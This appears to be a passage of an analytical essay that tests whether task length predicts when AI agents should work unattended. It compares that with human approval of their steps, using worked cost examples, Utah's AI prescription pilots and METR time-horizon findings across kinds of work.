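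### Ten thousand small jobs

Suppose the developer has 10,000 customer messages to label by topic, and each takes her 20 seconds. Labeling them all by hand would take 55.6 hours. If a model writes the labels and she spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take 83.3 hours, 50% longer than labeling the messages herself. The ratio is the same for a single message, but she loses only ten seconds, which is too little to matter.

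The earlier rule for when a review is worthwhile applies here too. If 1% of the labels are wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, a 30-second approval is worthwhile only if a wrong label would waste more than 62 minutes of her time. Even then, labelling the messages herself would be quicker.

Checking a random sample of 300 labels would take her only two and a half hours. If 1% of all the labels were wrong, there would be only a 5% chance that the sample contained no errors. So if she finds none, she can be fairly confident that fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 labels are wrong.

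Under METR's rule against tasks that anyone could trivially split, the whole batch can't count as one 56-hour task. Counting it that way also wouldn't help the hypothesis much, because single calls should then do badly on the batch. They don't, because a short script can send each message to the model separately, as with the templates.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah removes approvals in stages from a short medical task, prescribing acne treatments. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) exempts Nolla Health from some state rules for twelve months from launch. Utah does not endorse the product, and the company may not disclaim liability for harm the AI causes. The AI is already prescribing for some patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

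*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

*Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*, a news summary reposted by the forum user Responsibility2nd (2026), reports that patients spend 10 to 15 minutes on a questionnaire and a facial scan, and that the AI must hand a case to a doctor if it can't confidently choose a treatment. The app costs $4.99 a month, while an ordinary visit costs $150 to $300.

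The patient supplies the information and software picks the treatment, so in the first stage the physician's approval is most of the professional labour. Suppose an approval takes three minutes and the physician costs $200 an hour. Each approval then costs $10, twice the monthly fee. For 10,000 patients, approving every patient's treatment would take 500 hours. Under the staged plan, approving treatment for the first 500 patients would take 25 hours, and reviewing a sample of 20 patients each week for a year would take another 52 hours.

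The early stages give some evidence of safety, but little evidence about rare errors. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.6%, or 60 patients in 10,000. Nolla says clinicians agree with its recommendations more than 96% of the time, but two doctors may reasonably choose different acne creams, so disagreement is a poor measure of error. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, argues that such tools should not practise medicine autonomously.

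Utah could design the pilot this way only because the task repeats. It can use five hundred similar cases to judge whether the approvals are still needed, but the developer will do her time-zone project only once. In this respect, a short, common task is a better candidate for autonomy than a long, unusual one.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew prescriptions. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the company's argument that renewing a blood pressure drug for a stable patient takes little clinical judgement but still requires review and approval. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead says that the first 250 renewals in each drug class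 must be approved, and that about 10% are then checked at random. With ten drug classes, that would mean 2,500 approvals.

The renewal pilot excludes new diagnoses, higher-risk drugs and drugs that need regular laboratory tests. Those limits depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how soon anyone would notice it. A renewal takes about the same time for any drug. Neither pilot yet shows that removing the approval is safe.

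### Quick questions that one call cannot answer

Some short tasks are impossible without looking something up. If the developer wants to know how many bookings customers moved last week, she can query the database in thirty seconds, but a model without access to it can only guess. An agent that can run the query will do much better, and it may not need approval because it only reads data. The premium is therefore large compared with a single call and almost zero compared with a gated design, the reverse of the payment example.

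Access to the data accounts for most of this advantage. A fixed workflow could have the model write one query, let an ordinary program run it, and pass the result back to the model to summarize. This still counts as a single-call design because the number of calls is fixed.

An agent becomes useful when nobody knows in advance how many look-ups a question needs. Suppose each look-up has a probability *r* of showing that another is needed. A workflow with a fixed number *m* of look-ups then leaves a fraction *r*^*m* of questions unanswered. With two look-ups, it fails on 1% of questions if *r* is 0.1 and on 25% if *r* is 0.5. Counting moved bookings is a question with a low *r*, and finding out why a total is wrong is closer to one with a high *r*, though either might take a person only a few minutes.

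### Long work that is mostly waiting

Suppose a lawsuit takes 300 hours of skilled work spread over 18 months, or about 13,000 calendar hours. An agent drafts the filings, and a lawyer approves 50 of them, each after an overnight wait of 16 hours. If every wait delayed the case, together they would add 800 hours, or 6%. Most would not delay it, because the lawyer can read a draft while the court is still considering an earlier filing. At ten minutes each, the approvals take the lawyer about eight hours, so an agent that needs approval still saves most of the 300 hours of work.

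The formula for the slowdown from approvals shows why. Let *e* be the time the agent spends at each step waiting for someone or something else. On a very long run with an approval at every step, the ratio of gated to unattended time approaches

1 + *w*/(*a* + *e*)

With 30-second steps and one-minute approvals, the limit was 3. If each step also involves an hour's wait for a laboratory machine or a customer's reply, the limit falls to 1.02, and making the agent faster changes almost nothing.

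Long work can also gain little from an agent if it divides into independent pieces, as the 240 templates did. The steps in the lawsuit depend on each other, so the agent may be far more useful than single calls, but the approvals reduce its usefulness very little.

### Work that only an expert can judge

A third group of long tasks gains little from unattended work because no test can show whether the result is good. An example is designing AI evaluations, one of the judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues set in November 2026.

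METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, but models have improved at this kind of task. According to Newsroom America, METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A model can apparently clear that bar without producing a design the staff would use. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

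Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That task probably uses the same material as METR's September test of Opus 5.5, which included a set of previously rated conceptual arguments and four other tasks (METR, 2026). One of the four was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, where performance can be judged largely by training time.

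Models have kept improving on work that can be measured like this. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results in the training competition. But METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. In June, METR had seen the earlier Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task.

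Task length doesn't explain these results well. Scoring one argument presumably takes a person minutes, while designing an evaluation could take days. Models fell short on both, though the same generation of models can complete programming tasks that take a person a day or more.

When only an expert can judge the result, requiring early approval may be worth the delay. Suppose an evaluation takes an expert 40 hours to design and six hours to assess. By the earlier rule, an unattended run is worth starting only if it has more than a 15% chance of producing something useful. If an agent completes ten designs unattended, the expert spends 60 hours assessing them. If the agent must first submit an outline of each design, which takes 20 minutes to read, and the expert rejects nine of the ten, the expert spends a little over nine hours in total. The autonomy premium is then negative, provided that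 the expert can recognise bad designs from their outlines.

### Where length fails to predict success

The hypothesis also depends on task length predicting what agents can do. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tested this outside METR's own tasks. The researchers ran almost no new experiments and instead used nine existing benchmarks that had published scores and some information about how long the tasks take people. They fitted nearly the same curve as before, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but used a different method for self-driving.

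| Kind of task | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

The gap for visual computer use is large enough to reverse a decision about whether to delegate. If an agent has a software horizon of 100 minutes and a computer-use horizon of two minutes, and both curves have the slope of 0.86 used earlier, it succeeds on 88% of ten-minute software tasks and 20% of ten-minute jobs that require clicking through a website.

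Poor perception is one cause of the low scores. The paper on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Poor perception may not explain the low scores on the other benchmark, WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume the same slope as for software.

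Within computer use, longer tasks could still be harder than shorter ones. For questions about videos, though, length has little effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 minutes to an hour, so its odds of success fell by a factor of about 2.2. On METR's curve for software, making a task 15 times as long would cut the odds by a factor of 10.

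Long videos might contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the model's success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could be zero. METR suspects that a question takes about the same number of basic steps whether the video is long or short. People can skip through a video, so its running time is a poor guide to how long a person would need to answer. The result is therefore evidence against measuring task length by the amount of material, but less clear evidence against measuring it by human time.

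SWE-Lancer consists of freelance software jobs with known prices. A job that pays more should usually take longer, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with price. This surprised METR because the jobs seem similar to those in its own tests. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa wrote for METR that he still did not know the reason. Prices may be a bad proxy for hours, since a client might pay more for an urgent job or one that nobody else wants. Whatever the reason, a firm could not have used price to choose which jobs o1 should do alone.

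Newer results show more clearly that these horizons have grown than that the pattern across kinds of work has changed. In early 2025, horizons for computer use were 50 times shorter than those for software. That gap is 5.6 doublings, or a lag of about two years at one doubling every four months. If that lag has held, agents should reach horizons of an hour or two on visual computer tasks by early 2027, long enough for many office jobs. But Kwa's January note still described differences of orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

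Large differences also exist within software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. The odds of success differ by a factor of 11. On METR's curve, task length alone could explain this gap only if the coding tasks took people about 17 times as long as the checks.

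### Rival explanations

Reaction time, volume, dependent steps, reversibility and feedback each explain some of these cases better than task length does. The table shows the added value of autonomy over a gated design separately from its added value over single calls, because the two often differ.

| Job | Human time | Premium over approvals | Premium over single calls | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
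| Judge a payment | 20 seconds | very large | none | deadline of seconds |
| Label 10,000 messages | 20 seconds each | large | small | volume |
| Count moved bookings | 30 seconds | almost none | large without a look-up | access to data |
| Move the site to time zones | 8 hours | large | large | many dependent steps |
| Conduct a lawsuit | 300 hours | small | probably large | outside delays |
| Design an AI evaluation | 40 hours | possibly negative | unclear | no test of quality |

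The premium over approvals can be written without mentioning length at all. For one job, let *k* be the number of approvals and *w* the time each takes. Let *m* be the chance that waiting makes the result late and *V* the loss if it does. Let *q* be the chance of a harmful error, *d* the chance that the approver catches it, and *L* the loss it would cause. The premium is

*kw* + *mV* − *qdL*

Dependent steps tend to raise *k*. Reaction time affects *m*, and reversibility affects *L*. Quick, clear feedback lowers *q* because the agent can correct itself, and it can also raise *d*. Volume multiplies the whole expression.

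The premium can differ widely between two jobs that each take five minutes. The first is the restart at 3 am. Suppose approving it takes the developer half a minute, and count the six-hour outage as 360 minutes lost. If there is a 5% chance that restarting does ten hours of damage, and she would foresee 80% of such cases, the premium is 0.5 + 360 − 24, or about 336 minutes. The second job is sending corrected notices to 5,000 customers. Suppose she needs ten minutes to read the notice and a few hours' delay does no harm. If there is a 20% chance of a mistake that would take 40 hours to put right, and she would again catch 80% of such cases, the premium is 10 − 384, or −374 minutes. She should permit the restart in advance but require her approval for the notices.

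Feedback may have the most influence on how the premium changes over the next few years, because developers can train models most easily on work that a program can score. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI research with two kinds of judgement. The first is about whether the results of small experiments will carry over to large ones, which researchers can test, and the second is about whether an experiment measures anything valuable. The model predicts that AI will first outperform top experts in June 2027 if both improve at the same fast rate, or in February 2029 if the second improves a sixth as fast. The slower rate is an assumption, so the difference shows only how much could depend on feedback.

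### How far length can stand in for the others

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that length is a convenient stand-in for the other variables. Longer tasks usually have more dependent steps, more chances to do something irreversible and a longer wait before anyone knows whether the work succeeded. How long a task takes humans predicted most of the variation in success on METR's original tasks, so knowing only a job's length is still useful.

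METR's choice of tasks partly explains why length is such a good predictor in its suite. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Each is also a single piece of work and involves no conversation with a person. Feedback, independence and outside delays therefore vary much less in the suite than in ordinary work, so their effects would be hard to detect.

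Even within the suite, task length does not capture the effect of messiness, which Kwa and colleagues defined to include irreversible mistakes. Nguyen and Fithian found that length also predicts little among tasks of two to thirty minutes.

Task length is an even weaker predictor of the net burden of approvals, because longer tasks tend to involve both more approvals (*k*) and more frequent errors (*q*). More approvals add to the burden, but when errors are more frequent, approvals can catch more of them. Length alone can't determine which effect is bigger. On the time-zone project, stepwise approval takes 48 minutes, but a single approval before the corrected notices go out might save days.

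Researchers could test what length adds by comparing short and long tasks with the same number of dependent steps, equally good tests, no outside deadlines and similar consequences for mistakes. If the added value of autonomy still grew with the time a human would need, the cause would have to be something else that comes with longer work, such as harder thinking within each step. If it didn't, a developer deciding which tasks to leave unattended would learn more by counting steps and looking for irreversible actions than by estimating hours.
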